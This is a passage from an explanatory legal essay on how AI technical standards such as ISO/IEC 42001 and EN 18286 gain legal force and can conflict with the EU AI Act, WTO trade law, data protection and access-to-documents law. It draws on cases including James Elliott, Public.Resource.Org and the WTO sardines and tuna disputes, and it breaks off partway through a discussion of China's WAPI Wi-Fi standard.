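# When Technical AI Standards Conflict with Human Rights, Trade, Data Protection and Arms-Control Law

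## What standards bodies do, and what counts as a conflict with other law

A technical standard is a document that sets out agreed requirements, methods or definitions for a product, process or organisation. Paper sizes, electrical plugs and Wi-Fi all follow such standards. Most standards are voluntary, but governments often attach legal consequences to them, and a company that fully complies with a standard may still break another law.

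ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its use of AI. A company that sells hiring software can follow it fully and still have no accepted proof that it complies with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, including hiring software, to run a quality management system, and the European Commission holds that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match that requirement. A comparison by BSI (2026), the British standards body, shows that, among other gaps, ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Since October 2026, a separate European standard, EN 18286, has provided accepted proof, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

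Whether such a mismatch is a legal conflict depends on who wrote the standard, what gives it force and how strictly one defines "conflict".

### Who writes standards

A standards body writes technical standards by consensus among its members. Consensus means that no important group keeps up its opposition, so some members may still disagree. Five bodies, or pairs of bodies, matter most for AI.

| Body | Members | How a standard passes | Legal status |
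|---|---|---|---|
| ISO (International Organization for Standardization) | One national standards body per country, from more than 170 countries | Two-thirds of the committee's participating countries in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Private association in Geneva |
| IEC (International Electrotechnical Commission) | One national committee per country | Same thresholds as ISO | Private association in Geneva |
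| ITU (International Telecommunication Union) | 194 states; companies and universities take part alongside them | Mostly by consensus in study groups; states decide on texts with policy implications | United Nations agency with its own treaty |
| IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers) | Individual engineers; companies can join its standards arm | At least 75% of a ballot group must vote, and 75% of those votes must be in favour | Non-profit professional association in the United States |
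| CEN and CENELEC (the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standards) | National bodies from 34 European countries | National votes, with larger populations counting for more | Private associations in Brussels, which EU law recognises as standards bodies |

Individuals and companies cannot join ISO, according to its account of membership. They take part through their national standards body, which picks the experts and casts the country's single vote. In Luxembourg, for instance, the national body ILNAS runs an AI committee whose 28 delegates can work on both European and international AI standards.

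A country's vote at ISO is also not a government's vote, because ISO is a non-governmental organisation and many of its members, including BSI, are not ministries. A national standards body may vote for a standard on a point that its state would never accept in a treaty. ITU is the exception because its members are states, but its technical "Recommendations" are still voluntary. Only certain other ITU texts, such as the Radio Regulations on the use of radio frequencies, bind states as treaties.

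European standards place more obligations on national standards bodies than ISO standards do. A national body may ignore an ISO standard, but members of CEN and CENELEC must adopt every European standard as a national one and withdraw national standards that contradict it. The duty to adopt is printed on the cover of the drafts that bodies such as Slovenia's SIST (2026) circulate.

They usually hold an enquiry, in which national bodies comment and vote, and then a formal vote on the revised text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out a temporary exception under which certain AI standards can skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version, so a standard could be published before an objection about, for example, a conflict with privacy law is addressed.

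### SC 42, JTC 21 and the Vienna Agreement

Two committees write most of the AI standards that matter for law. One is SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI, which wrote ISO/IEC 42001. According to its ISO page, the subcommittee was created in 2017 and the American National Standards Institute holds its secretariat. The iTeh Standards catalogue page *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* lists 45 published standards.

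JTC 21 is the joint CEN-CENELEC committee that writes the standards for the EU AI Act. The two bodies set it up in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, from risk management to human oversight. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings to check that the drafts fit the Act, but they do not write the drafts. How open this process is to outsiders remains disputed. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the request in its title came from the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

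The two committees start from different ideas of risk. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by the Commission's in-house researchers, says that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. When a bank scores loan applicants with AI, its main risk is lending to people who default, while an applicant's main risk is an unfair refusal, which may cost the bank almost nothing. A standard can therefore handle the bank's risk very well and do little about the applicant's.

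Europe could avoid much of this divergence by using international standards, and it has had an arrangement for doing so since 1991, when ISO and CEN signed the Vienna Agreement to avoid writing the same standard twice. Under the agreement, they can draft a standard together and vote on it in parallel, or one can adopt what the other has already published. According to the webinar slides in CEN and ISO's *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement and the different cooperation modalities* (2026), ISO leads by default and identical standards are "the highest goal", but either side may proceed separately if the joint work does not give the results it expected.

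The figures in the slides suggest that CEN usually either adopts an ISO standard unchanged or doesn't use it. About 35% of CEN's portfolio is ISO standards under a European label, and only 0.17% is ISO standards that CEN modified. Among the standards that CEN offers for use with EU laws, the share that is identical to or based on ISO standards falls to 28.5%. Some of that gap may reflect which industries EU law covers, but it is also consistent with a pattern in which CEN writes its own text when an ISO standard doesn't fit well with EU legislation.

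CENELEC has a similar pact with the IEC, the Frankfurt Agreement, and the two bodies' standards are much more closely aligned. By CEN-CENELEC's count, 80% of CENELEC standards are identical to or based on IEC publications. SC 42 is an exception because it belongs to JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, whose work CENELEC (2023) lists as permanently exempt from parallel drafting. An SC 42 text that becomes a European standard is therefore usually adopted after it is finished. According to *Bridging legislation and innovation*, by the CEN and CENELEC staff members Amirifar and Collot, JTC 21 adopts some of these texts to keep the divergence small.

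ISO/IEC 42001 took that route. It has been a European standard since 2026, and the German standards body, DIN (2026), lists one committee each in SC 42, JTC 21 and Germany as responsible for the same text. The company with the hiring software therefore follows a standard that is both international and European, but it still cannot use it as proof under the AI Act.

### Four fields of law

Human rights law protects people against abuses of power. Treaties such as the European Convention on Human Rights bind the states that ratify them, and individuals can take those states to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions at all times and member states when they implement EU law. National courts and the EU's Court of Justice enforce it. These rights mostly apply to companies through ordinary legislation, such as bans on discrimination.

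Trade law protects access to foreign markets. World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements bind governments, and only governments can bring cases under them. One of these agreements, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), covers product rules and standards. Its most relevant requirement here is that governments base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

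Data protection law governs what others may do with information about a person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation binds companies and public bodies directly, including firms abroad that offer goods or services to people in the EU. National data protection authorities enforce it, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Export controls and arms control both serve security. Export controls are domestic or EU laws that stop companies and researchers from sending sensitive goods, software or know-how to certain buyers without a licence. Licensing agencies, customs officers and prosecutors enforce them. Arms control treaties bind states and limit or ban weapons. Their enforcement is uneven, since inspectors check chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate.

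Different people can thus be responsible when the same AI standard conflicts with different laws. An engineer who follows the standard may personally breach an export rule. If the standard conflicts with trade law, the engineer has done nothing wrong, and the government that wrote the standard into its legislation is responsible.

### Narrow and wide conflict

International lawyers have argued for decades over when two rules conflict. In his 1953 article *The Conflict of Law-Making Treaties*, the British lawyer C. Wilfred Jenks gave the classic narrow definition, under which two treaties conflict only if a state that has joined both cannot comply with both at once.

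Suppose one law requires providers of interview software to keep every recording for five years, as a logging standard prescribes, and another requires them to delete the same recordings after six months. In the seventh month, a provider breaks one of the two laws whether it keeps the recordings or deletes them.

If one treaty allows what another forbids, there is no conflict in Jenks's strict sense, because the state can comply with both by not using the permission. Joost Pauwelyn, a Belgian scholar of trade law, rejected that limit in *Conflict of Norms in Public International Law* (2003). He held that two rules conflict when one of them is a breach of the other, or has led or may lead to one, and that a permission can meet this test as well as a duty. In a wide conflict, one rule permits, or presumes lawful, what another forbids.

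Suppose a standard for hiring software treats a system as fair if its error rates for men and women differ by less than five percentage points, and a law presumes that anyone who follows the standard has met its fairness requirement. A separate equality law forbids any unjustified disadvantage, however small. A provider with a gap of four points is presumed to comply with the first law but may be in breach of the second. The provider can still obey both laws by doing better than the standard requires.

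There is a decent case for the narrow definition. States that sign two treaties presumably mean to keep both, and a judge who finds conflicts too readily will set aside rules that could have applied together. But when one treaty permits what another prohibits, the narrow definition lets the prohibition prevail without anyone having to argue for it, even if a government bargained for the permission. WTO panels have used both definitions. In 1997 the panel on the EU's banana imports accepted that an explicit permission could conflict with a prohibition, but a year later the panel on Indonesia's car programme again required mutually exclusive obligations. The choice of definition can decide a case, because treaty law's rules on which treaty prevails apply only when there is a conflict.

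Under the wide definition, conduct should count as permitted only if a rule positively allows it or presumes it lawful. If silence counted as permission, every strict law would conflict with every lenient one.

Most conflicts involving standards are of the wide kind, because standards are voluntary and anyone can avoid a contradiction by departing from them. The word "shall" in a standard binds only those who want to claim that they conform. AI standards also tend to prescribe processes and let users set the thresholds, which usually leaves room for a setting that satisfies the other law too. The harm comes when people treat the standard as enough. A firm has little reason to go beyond a standard that earns it a legal presumption of compliance, and under EU law, as the European Commission explains, that presumption leaves the authorities to prove that a product falls short. Narrow conflicts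 arise mainly when a law makes a standard compulsory, or when a device can communicate with others only by following it exactly.

### A standard is not a law

Jenks and Pauwelyn were writing about rules that bind states. A standard is neither a treaty nor a statute, and by itself it creates no legal permission or presumption. It gets legal force only from a statute that refers to it, a Commission decision, a public contract, or a trade agreement that requires governments to use international standards. The conflict is then usually between that measure and another law.

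This is why the same standard can be harmless in one setting and contentious in another. The Estonian standards body, EVS (2026), sells ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard and lists "None" in the field for linked directives or regulations. No EU law attaches a presumption of conformity to it, so it has no legal effect that could conflict with the AI Act, and a company can follow both. But if ISO/IEC 42001 is a relevant international standard for the Act's quality management rules under the TBT Agreement, the EU owes other WTO members a reason for not basing those rules on it. The tension is then between the AI Act and a trade agreement, and the company that bought the certificate is not a party to the dispute.

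## How a voluntary standard becomes a legal obligation

A company can ignore ISO/IEC 42001 without breaking the AI Act, but other standards are harder to ignore. A legislature can attach a legal advantage to a standard or require companies to follow it. A treaty can oblige states to apply technical rules. Buyers and courts can also give a standard weight without any legislation.

### Citation in the Official Journal

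Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements", meaning the results a product must achieve, and have left the technical detail to European standards. The AI Act follows this model. Article 15, for example, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no figure.

To fill such gaps, the Commission sends a standardisation request to CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, the European body for telecommunications standards. The request lists the legal provisions that need standards and sets deadlines, and the recipient has a month to accept or refuse it. The Commission made its 2023 request for AI standards before the Act was final and replaced it in 2025. CEN and CENELEC must now report every six months, including on how they have involved small companies and civil society groups.

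JTC 21 then drafts the standards. Each harmonised standard has an annex, usually called Annex Z, that matches the standard's clauses with the legal provisions they support. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue that the annex should do this clause by clause, because a vague match weakens the provider's legal protection and makes lawsuits more likely.

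The European Commission checks the finished standard before giving it legal effect. It often hires outside consultants for this, but for AI it has decided to rely on its own AI Office and in-house researchers. It listed some of its criteria in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. A standard should fit EU legislation, contain reproducible tests and avoid interpreting legal requirements. The last criterion is hard to meet for AI, because turning "appropriate level of accuracy" into a test with a pass mark requires interpreting the law.

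If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Article 40 of the AI Act then gives providers a presumption of conformity. Authorities must presume that a high-risk system that conforms to the standard also meets the Act's requirements, but only those the standard covers. So a provider who follows a cited standard on quality management gains no presumption about its training data. Citation under the AI Act also creates no presumption under data protection or equality law.

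The standards bodies can decline the Commission's request for a standard, and the Commission can decline to cite the finished standard. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Under Article 82 of the AI Act, national authorities can also demand changes to an individual high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. People affected by an AI system can comment on a draft standard during the public enquiry, but they cannot lodge a formal objection.

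If the standards bodies refused, Article 41 would allow the Commission to adopt common specifications, which create the same presumption. The Commission said in its February reply that it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### Why providers rarely depart from a cited standard

A provider may ignore the standard, which is why EU law describes harmonised standards as voluntary. But one that departs from a cited standard must prove compliance another way.

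Suppose two firms sell hiring software. One follows EN 18286, the cited standard on quality management, and can show an inspector its records for each clause. The other has designed its own quality system and has to persuade an inspector, who has no shared method for checking it, that it satisfies every element of Article 17, the Act's provision on quality management. The second firm's system may be better, but the firm will probably spend more on lawyers and documentation to show that it complies.

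Providers of certain high-risk systems, chiefly biometric ones, may assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, they must pay for an outside assessment. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, count this among the reasons why companies find it "difficult if not impossible" to comply without the standards.

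EU law counts rules that are compulsory only in practice as technical regulations, which member states must notify to the Commission in draft. Its examples include national laws that refer to a technical specification and presume that anyone who follows it complies with the law. The Commission's own system of citing standards works the same way, yet the cited standards officially remain optional.

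Providers still have some choice, though. A large developer with well-documented test methods may find it cheaper to defend them than to rebuild its products around a standard. Article 40 also covers parts of standards, so a provider can follow some clauses and use its own methods in place of others.

Governments have less room than companies to depart from a standard. Once a product meets a cited standard and carries the CE mark, the label that shows compliance with EU law, member states generally cannot add requirements. Germany tried to add them for construction products such as pipe seals and insulation, and lost in the Court of Justice in 2014. The AI Act likewise prevents states from restricting AI systems unless the Act authorises it. A government that finds a standard on discrimination too lax therefore cannot simply legislate a stricter rule for the same systems. Its main remedy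 is a formal objection, which the Commission decides on.

### Direct reference in a statute

A legislature can also write an existing standard into law by name, making compliance with it an ordinary legal duty. The regulated company can then no longer prove compliance another way unless the statute allows it. The standards body may have written the text years earlier for other purposes, and it usually has no say in whether the legislature adopts it.

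The EU's tobacco directive makes ISO methods for measuring tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide legally binding, which led to a long court battle over whether those methods protect smokers. American states and cities do the same with building codes that private organisations write.

If a law refers to a particular edition of a standard, companies may have to follow an outdated text until legislators amend the law. If the law refers to the standard "as amended", a private committee can change legal duties without a vote in parliament. Courts in several countries, including Germany and the United States, have restricted such references for that reason.

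China has a more direct method, because the state issues some national standards as mandatory. One of them, which took effect in September 2025, specifies how online services must label AI-generated content. Such standards have no voluntary stage, so a company can only try to influence the text before the authorities adopt it.

### Treaties that bind states to technical rules

Some treaties oblige states to apply technical rules that an international organisation writes and updates. The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the best-known such system, under the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. ICAO's 36-state Council adopts aviation standards by a two-thirds majority and attaches them to the convention as annexes. The standards take effect unless a majority of ICAO's members disapproves.

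A single state can still refuse to follow a standard, but Article 38 of the Chicago Convention requires it to notify ICAO of the difference. A state that gives no notice is in effect committed to the standard. If a state applies lower standards, other states need not recognise its aircraft certificates and pilots' licences. Over the high seas, states cannot opt out of ICAO's rules of the air.

ICAO's system can also incorporate standards written by other bodies. One annex obliges states to issue machine-readable passports that follow an ICAO specification, which relies on ISO and IEC standards for the passport's chip and the digital photograph on it. A committee's voluntary format for facial images thus came to shape what governments store about their citizens. Other ICAO standards cover the transfer of passenger data, which privacy law also regulates.

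The ITU Radio Regulations can also make a voluntary standard binding. Member states revise the Regulations at a conference every three or four years, and they must follow any of ITU's voluntary Recommendations that the text incorporates by reference. States can enter reservations, and they keep their freedom over military radio. They may also use a frequency in breach of the rules if they cause no harmful interference to others and claim no protection from such interference.

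In both systems the duty falls on states. An airline or a maker of radio equipment is bound only through national law, such as a licence condition. So far, AI standards have not become binding in this way. The closest equivalent is the TBT Agreement, which requires governments to build on international standards (Article 2.4) and creates a presumption in favour of those that do (Article 2.5).

### Contracts, tenders, certificates and negligence

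Private parties can make any standard binding between themselves by requiring it in a contract. If a bank's contract requires its software supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a supplier that loses the certificate is in breach, even though no law requires one. The supplier can refuse the clause but may lose the sale.

Public authorities do the same on a larger scale when they buy goods and services. Under the EU's 2014 directive on public procurement, they may refer to standards when describing what they want, but they must add the words "or equivalent". As with citation, a bidder can then offer something else but has to prove that it meets the same need.

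A company may need a certificate to sell its product even when buyers are not obliged to ask for one. Fra.bo, an Italian company, sold copper pipe fittings in Germany with a certificate from DVGW, a private association for the gas and water industry. DVGW added a 3,000-hour test to its standard and refused to renew the certificate. German law presumed that certified fittings were lawful, and hardly anyone bought uncertified ones. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that EU rules on the free movement of goods applied to DVGW, although it was a private body, because it in effect controlled who could sell fittings. Gornet and Maxwell treat the case as proof that a legal presumption can make a standard compulsory in practice.

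Courts also use standards to judge whether someone took enough care. A hospital that ignored a widely used standard for testing diagnostic software would have trouble defending that choice in court if a patient was harmed. Following the standard helps, but it is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for lacking working radios that could have warned its crews of a storm, although few tug owners supplied them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reasoned similarly in a 1998 dispute over sound insulation, describing DIN standards as private recommendations that may reflect accepted engineering practice or lag behind it.

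This route leaves the judge with the most freedom because it requires no presumption. It also exposes companies to standards they never chose to use. An expert witness may measure a developer's conduct against an AI testing standard the developer has never read.

### *James Elliott*: harmonised standards as part of EU law

Until 2016 it was unclear what kind of legal object a cited standard was. The answer came from a dispute about crushed stone.

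James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin, on a layer of compacted stone bought from Irish Asphalt. Cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings and made the building unusable. The builder paid €1.5 million for repairs and sued. The Irish High Court found that the stone contained pyrite, a sulphur mineral, and failed the Irish version of EN 13242, a harmonised standard for such material. It held that Irish Asphalt had broken the contract. On appeal, Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had the power to interpret the standard, even though a private association had written it.

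In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because a harmonised standard with a published reference "forms part of EU law". The Court can interpret texts from outside the EU institutions if those texts implement EU law. The Commission had ordered the standard, monitored the work and published the reference, and only that publication gave the standard legal effects. A product that met the standard could then circulate throughout the EU. The Court accepted that a manufacturer could prove compliance by other means, but held that this did not remove the standard's legal effects.

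The rest of the judgment limited the standard's legal effect. The Court held that the standard's method for measuring sulphur did not bind the Irish judges on how or when to test the stone. The EU directive dealt with market access and did not affect national rules of evidence in contract disputes. The presumption of fitness also did not oblige the Irish courts to find that the stone was of merchantable quality under Irish sales law.

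The same reasoning should apply to AI, so a standard would have less legal force outside the AI Act than under it. A provider that follows EN 18286 can rely on the presumption of conformity when a regulator enforces the AI Act, but a customer can still sue if the product does not do what the contract promised.

Lawyers disagreed about how far the ruling reached. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards (2024)* argues that the phrase "part of Union law" concerned only the Court's power to answer questions from national courts. That reading has support in the judgment, because the Irish court's question was about exactly this power. But the Court based its answer on the standard's legal effects, which exist whether or not a national court asks about them.

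### *Public.Resource.Org*: the right to read the standard

The narrow reading became hard to defend in 2024. In 2018, two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org in the United States and Right to Know in Ireland, had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. The standards supported the EU's toy safety directive and its chemicals regulation, REACH, according to Verfassungsblog (2024), a constitutional law blog. The Commission refused. Under the EU's regulation on access to documents, an institution must withhold a document if disclosure would harm commercial interests, including copyright, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld the refusal.

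On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the Commission's decision. It relied on its ruling in *James Elliott* that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects. It added that the rule of law, one of the EU's founding values, requires free access to EU law for everyone. People need to know their rights and duties, and they may need a standard to check whether a product meets the law. One of the four standards was compulsory because REACH prescribed it as the test for nickel. The Court concluded that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure.

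Standards bodies had argued that sales of standards pay for writing them. The Court did not dispute the commercial harm, since its test assumes that such harm can be outweighed. It also left open whether copyright protects harmonised standards, although its adviser in the case, Advocate General Laila Medina, had argued that it does not. In a statement on a later judgment, CEN and CENELEC (2026) presented the Court's silence as leaving copyright protection untouched.

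That interpretation affects what free access means in practice. According to *The end of the "paywall" for standards?*, an article from KAN, Germany's commission on workplace safety and standards, DIN lets people read harmonised standards online for free but charges for downloads and printed copies. Its free platform had 446 standards. Only 3,614 of CEN and CENELEC's 24,982 standards were harmonised in early 2026, so the ruling leaves most of their catalogue behind a paywall. DIN reported no financial loss so far, partly because it reads the judgment narrowly. Slovenia's government instead uses tax money to make harmonised standards free to the public.

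American courts face the same question without the EU's system for citing standards. KAN also reports that in April 2026 an appeals court in Philadelphia sided with UpCodes, a service that publishes building codes, against the standards organisation ASTM International. The court held that fair use outweighed ASTM's commercial rights once a state had copied ASTM's standards into law.

### ISO and IEC against the Commission

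Many harmonised standards reproduce ISO or IEC texts, which the 2024 judgment did not mention separately. The Commission read the judgment as covering all harmonised standards, including those derived from international ones. National Board of Trade Sweden's *Uncertainty in standardisation* notes that this reading leaves the standards bodies without compensation. In September 2024 the Commission decided to release some ISO and IEC standards to people who had requested them.

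ISO and IEC sued in the General Court that December. The case notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *International Electrotechnical Commission and ISO v Commission* (2025), sets out their arguments. They argue that the 2024 judgment concerned only European harmonised standards, and that the Commission never weighed the public interest in releasing international ones. They also claim that disclosure takes their property without fair compensation, contrary to the EU Charter. Finally, they object that the Commission gives the texts to anyone in the world who asks, including people to whom EU law does not apply.

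ISO and IEC also argue from trade law that the EU harms its international relations by giving their standards away, because WTO members rely on the two bodies to produce standards that reduce trade barriers. The conflict is unusual because the standards bodies themselves invoke the TBT Agreement against an EU institution's reading of the rule of law.

The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, but another judgment has changed the outlook. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) summarises the cigarette-testing case, in which the judges required free access to ISO standards that a directive prescribes and held that the EU must bear the cost. This weakens the claim that international standards are exempt from the principle of free access, but it strengthens the demand for payment. Disputes over requests for ISO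 texts continue. The European Ombudsman's *The failure of the European Commission to take a final decision* (2026) describes a case opened in August 2026 about a request for Spanish versions that the Commission had left undecided.

### Are drafts law?

Both landmark judgments concerned finished standards with published references. For AI, much of the argument has been about drafts, because JTC 21 makes the substantive choices long before citation.

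The European Commission holds that a draft standard is not EU law. A standard has no legal effects until its reference appears in the Official Journal, and the duty of disclosure in *Public.Resource.Org* depends on those effects. The Commission concludes that the judgment cannot create an overriding public interest in disclosing drafts, minutes, agendas or experts' contributions. It says it must refuse requests for these documents because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

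Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors corporate lobbying, argues instead that if the finished standard is part of EU law, the people who write it should follow the same principles of openness as other lawmakers. It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, consultants to name their clients, and JTC 21's minutes and working documents to be public. The group points out that these standards will affect fundamental rights, and says that a few large companies dominate the drafting. The Commission disputes that claim of dominance, citing a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

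The Commission is right about the status of drafts. Under *James Elliott*, a standard's legal effects depend on publication, and nobody can claim a presumption of conformity from a text that may still change. But the Commission's conclusion about access does not follow, because the access regulation covers any document that an EU institution holds, whether or not it is law. In 2018 the General Court annulled the European Parliament's refusal to release negotiating papers on a draft law about Europol, the EU's police agency. It reasoned that citizens must be able to follow lawmaking while it is under way.

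The Commission's best reply is that writing standards is not legislating. In *James Elliott*, the Court of Justice called harmonised standards implementation measures, and the access regulation promises the widest openness for legislative work. This distinction probably shouldn't count for much with AI, where a committee may decide how much unequal treatment a test allows.

The regulation also poses a practical obstacle because it applies only to documents that the institution holds. The Commission says that JTC 21's papers are on the standards bodies' platform and that it does not receive agendas and minutes directly. In the same reply, it says that five officials from its AI Office can access JTC 21's folders there. It is debatable whether being able to log in and read a document counts as holding it.

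No court has settled the matter. The European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, noted that the Court of Justice took no position in 2024 on documents from the drafting process. The Ombudsman later asked for more transparency, but that request does not bind the Commission, so a change would require the Commission's agreement, a new law or a judgment.

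## Conflicts with trade law

A government can keep out foreign goods without a tariff by requiring a plug, a label or a test that only domestic manufacturers use. The TBT Agreement, which binds all WTO members, limits this mainly through international standards. A government is fairly safe from complaint if it follows one and may have to defend itself if it doesn't. This is awkward for the EU, which has ordered its own AI standards although ISO and IEC already publish dozens.

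### What the agreement requires

The agreement distinguishes technical regulations from standards. As da Fonseca Azevedo explains in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (2024), WTO judges treat a document as a technical regulation if it applies to an identifiable product, sets characteristics for that product and makes compliance mandatory. A standard may have the same content, but a recognised body approves it and compliance is voluntary. The agreement also covers conformity assessment procedures, such as tests and inspections, which check whether a product meets the requirements.

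The main duty, in Article 2.4 of the WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, is for governments to use relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete, or the relevant parts of them, as a basis for their technical regulations. A government may depart from a standard that would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving a legitimate objective, for example because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. Article 2.2 gives examples of legitimate objectives, including national security, preventing deceptive practices, and protecting health, safety and the environment. Article 5.4 imposes a similar duty for conformity assessment.

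Under Article 2.5, WTO judges presume that a technical regulation creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade if it pursues one of the listed objectives and accords with international standards. A complainant can rebut the presumption. The rule resembles the EU's presumption of conformity, but it protects governments instead of companies. In a dispute over Australia's plain packaging for tobacco, a WTO panel held in 2018 that Article 2.5 requires a closer match with the standard than Article 2.4 does, and that the government relying on it must prove that its regulation meets the conditions.

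The Code of Good Practice in Annex 3 of the TBT Agreement sets rules for standards bodies. A body that accepts the code must not discriminate against foreign products. It must publish its work programme every six months and normally allow at least 60 days for comments on drafts. It must also base its standards on international ones unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate. The code gives "an insufficient level of protection" as a possible reason, which Article 2.4, the equivalent rule for technical regulations, does not mention. CEN and CENELEC have accepted the code, and the EU must take reasonable measures to ensure that they follow it.

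The agreement does not list the bodies that write international standards, although the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health does. In 2000 the TBT Committee, where all members sit, adopted six principles that help to fill the gap:

- **Transparency:** bodies publish their work and allow time for comments.
- **Openness:** the relevant bodies of all WTO members can take part at every stage.
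- **Impartiality and consensus:** the process favours no supplier, country or region.
- **Effectiveness and relevance:** standards respond to regulatory and market needs.
- **Coherence:** bodies avoid duplicating each other's work.
- **Development dimension:** developing countries get real opportunities to take part.

### Notification and specific trade concerns

Most disagreements over product rules never reach a judge. If a planned technical regulation may significantly affect trade and does not follow an international standard, the government must notify the WTO while it can still change the draft. Other members can send comments. A member that remains dissatisfied can explain its objection in the TBT Committee by raising a "specific trade concern". Other members may support the objection, and the government responsible replies. The committee does not vote or rule on who is right.

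Lachmann's *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* (2025) counts more than 61,000 notifications and 886 trade concerns under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade by late 2025. Only 57 formal disputes had involved the agreement, and 11 had led to findings under it. The agreement's committee may be preventing disputes, but members have recorded only 25 concerns as fully or partly resolved. Some concerns go on for years, including one about Chinese information security rules that members raised 37 times between 2011 and 2023.

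### Sardines: when a rule contradicts an international standard

In 1989 the European Communities (now the EU) reserved the name "sardines" for tins of a single species, *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in European waters. Under this rule, Peru could not use the word at all for the related Pacific fish it exported, *Sardinops sagax*. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a United Nations food standards body, had already adopted a standard covering 21 species. It reserved plain "sardines" for the European fish but let sellers of the other 20 use the word with a qualifier, as in "Peruvian sardines".

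The dispute reached the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, whose report, *European Communities* (2002), rejected most of the European arguments. The judges ruled that a standard can count without being adopted by consensus. ISO and IEC's own definition of a standard mentions consensus, but the TBT Agreement's definition leaves it out, and the judges took the omission to be deliberate. They also rejected the argument that the European rule concerned only *Sardina pilchardus*, comparing it to claiming that a minimum driving age of 16 has nothing to do with people under 16.

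The central question was what it means to use a standard "as a basis". The Europeans argued that a "rational relationship" between their regulation and the standard was enough, and noted that they had adopted the Codex paragraph reserving the plain name. The judges required "a very strong and very close relationship" and held that contradictory texts cannot have such a relationship. A government must also consider every relevant part of the standard, so the Europeans could not adopt one paragraph on names and ignore the next.

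The panel had required the EU to prove that the Codex standard was ineffective or inappropriate, but the Appellate Body held that Peru had to prove it was effective and appropriate. Peru still won, because the evidence did not show that consumers in most member states associated "sardines" only with the European species. In 2003 the EU changed its rule to allow other species to be sold as sardines if the label adds the fish's scientific name.

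### Tuna: when a standards body is not international

The United States did not let sellers label tuna from the eastern tropical Pacific "dolphin-safe" if it was caught by encircling dolphins with nets, a method Mexico's fleet used. Mexico argued that Article 2.4 required the United States to base its label on a standard from the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP), a regional treaty. That standard accepted encirclement if no dolphin was killed or seriously injured.

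In the WTO's *United States* (2012), the Appellate Body held that the AIDCP standard was not an international standard. An international standardising body must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members at every stage of its work, but states could join the AIDCP only by invitation, and its existing parties had to agree on each invitation by consensus. Mexico called the invitation a formality but could not show that a state received one automatically when it expressed interest.

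The Appellate Body drew this test partly from the six principles, which the panel in the sardines case had dismissed as "a policy statement of preference". It treated them as a later agreement among WTO members on how to read the treaty, which gave them legal weight. Its other requirements were not strict. A body need not have standard-setting as its main task, and may qualify even if it has written only one standard.

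The United States still lost the case, because its label rules were stricter for the Mexican fishing method than for methods that endangered dolphins in other oceans. It then extended its requirements to other fisheries and won the final appeal in 2018.

The ruling means that a group of like-minded governments cannot create an international AI standard under the TBT Agreement by writing one among themselves. European standards such as EN 18286 do not qualify either, because only European national bodies can be full members of CEN and CENELEC.

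### WAPI: when a government gives way without a ruling

In 2003 China issued a security standard for Wi-Fi equipment called WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure) and made it mandatory for devices sold in the country. WAPI differed from the international Wi-Fi standard, which ISO and IEC had adopted from the IEEE, in how devices identify each other and encrypt data. The government shared the secret encryption method only with selected Chinese companies, so a foreign manufacturer would have had to work with one of them, often a competitor, to sell its products in China.

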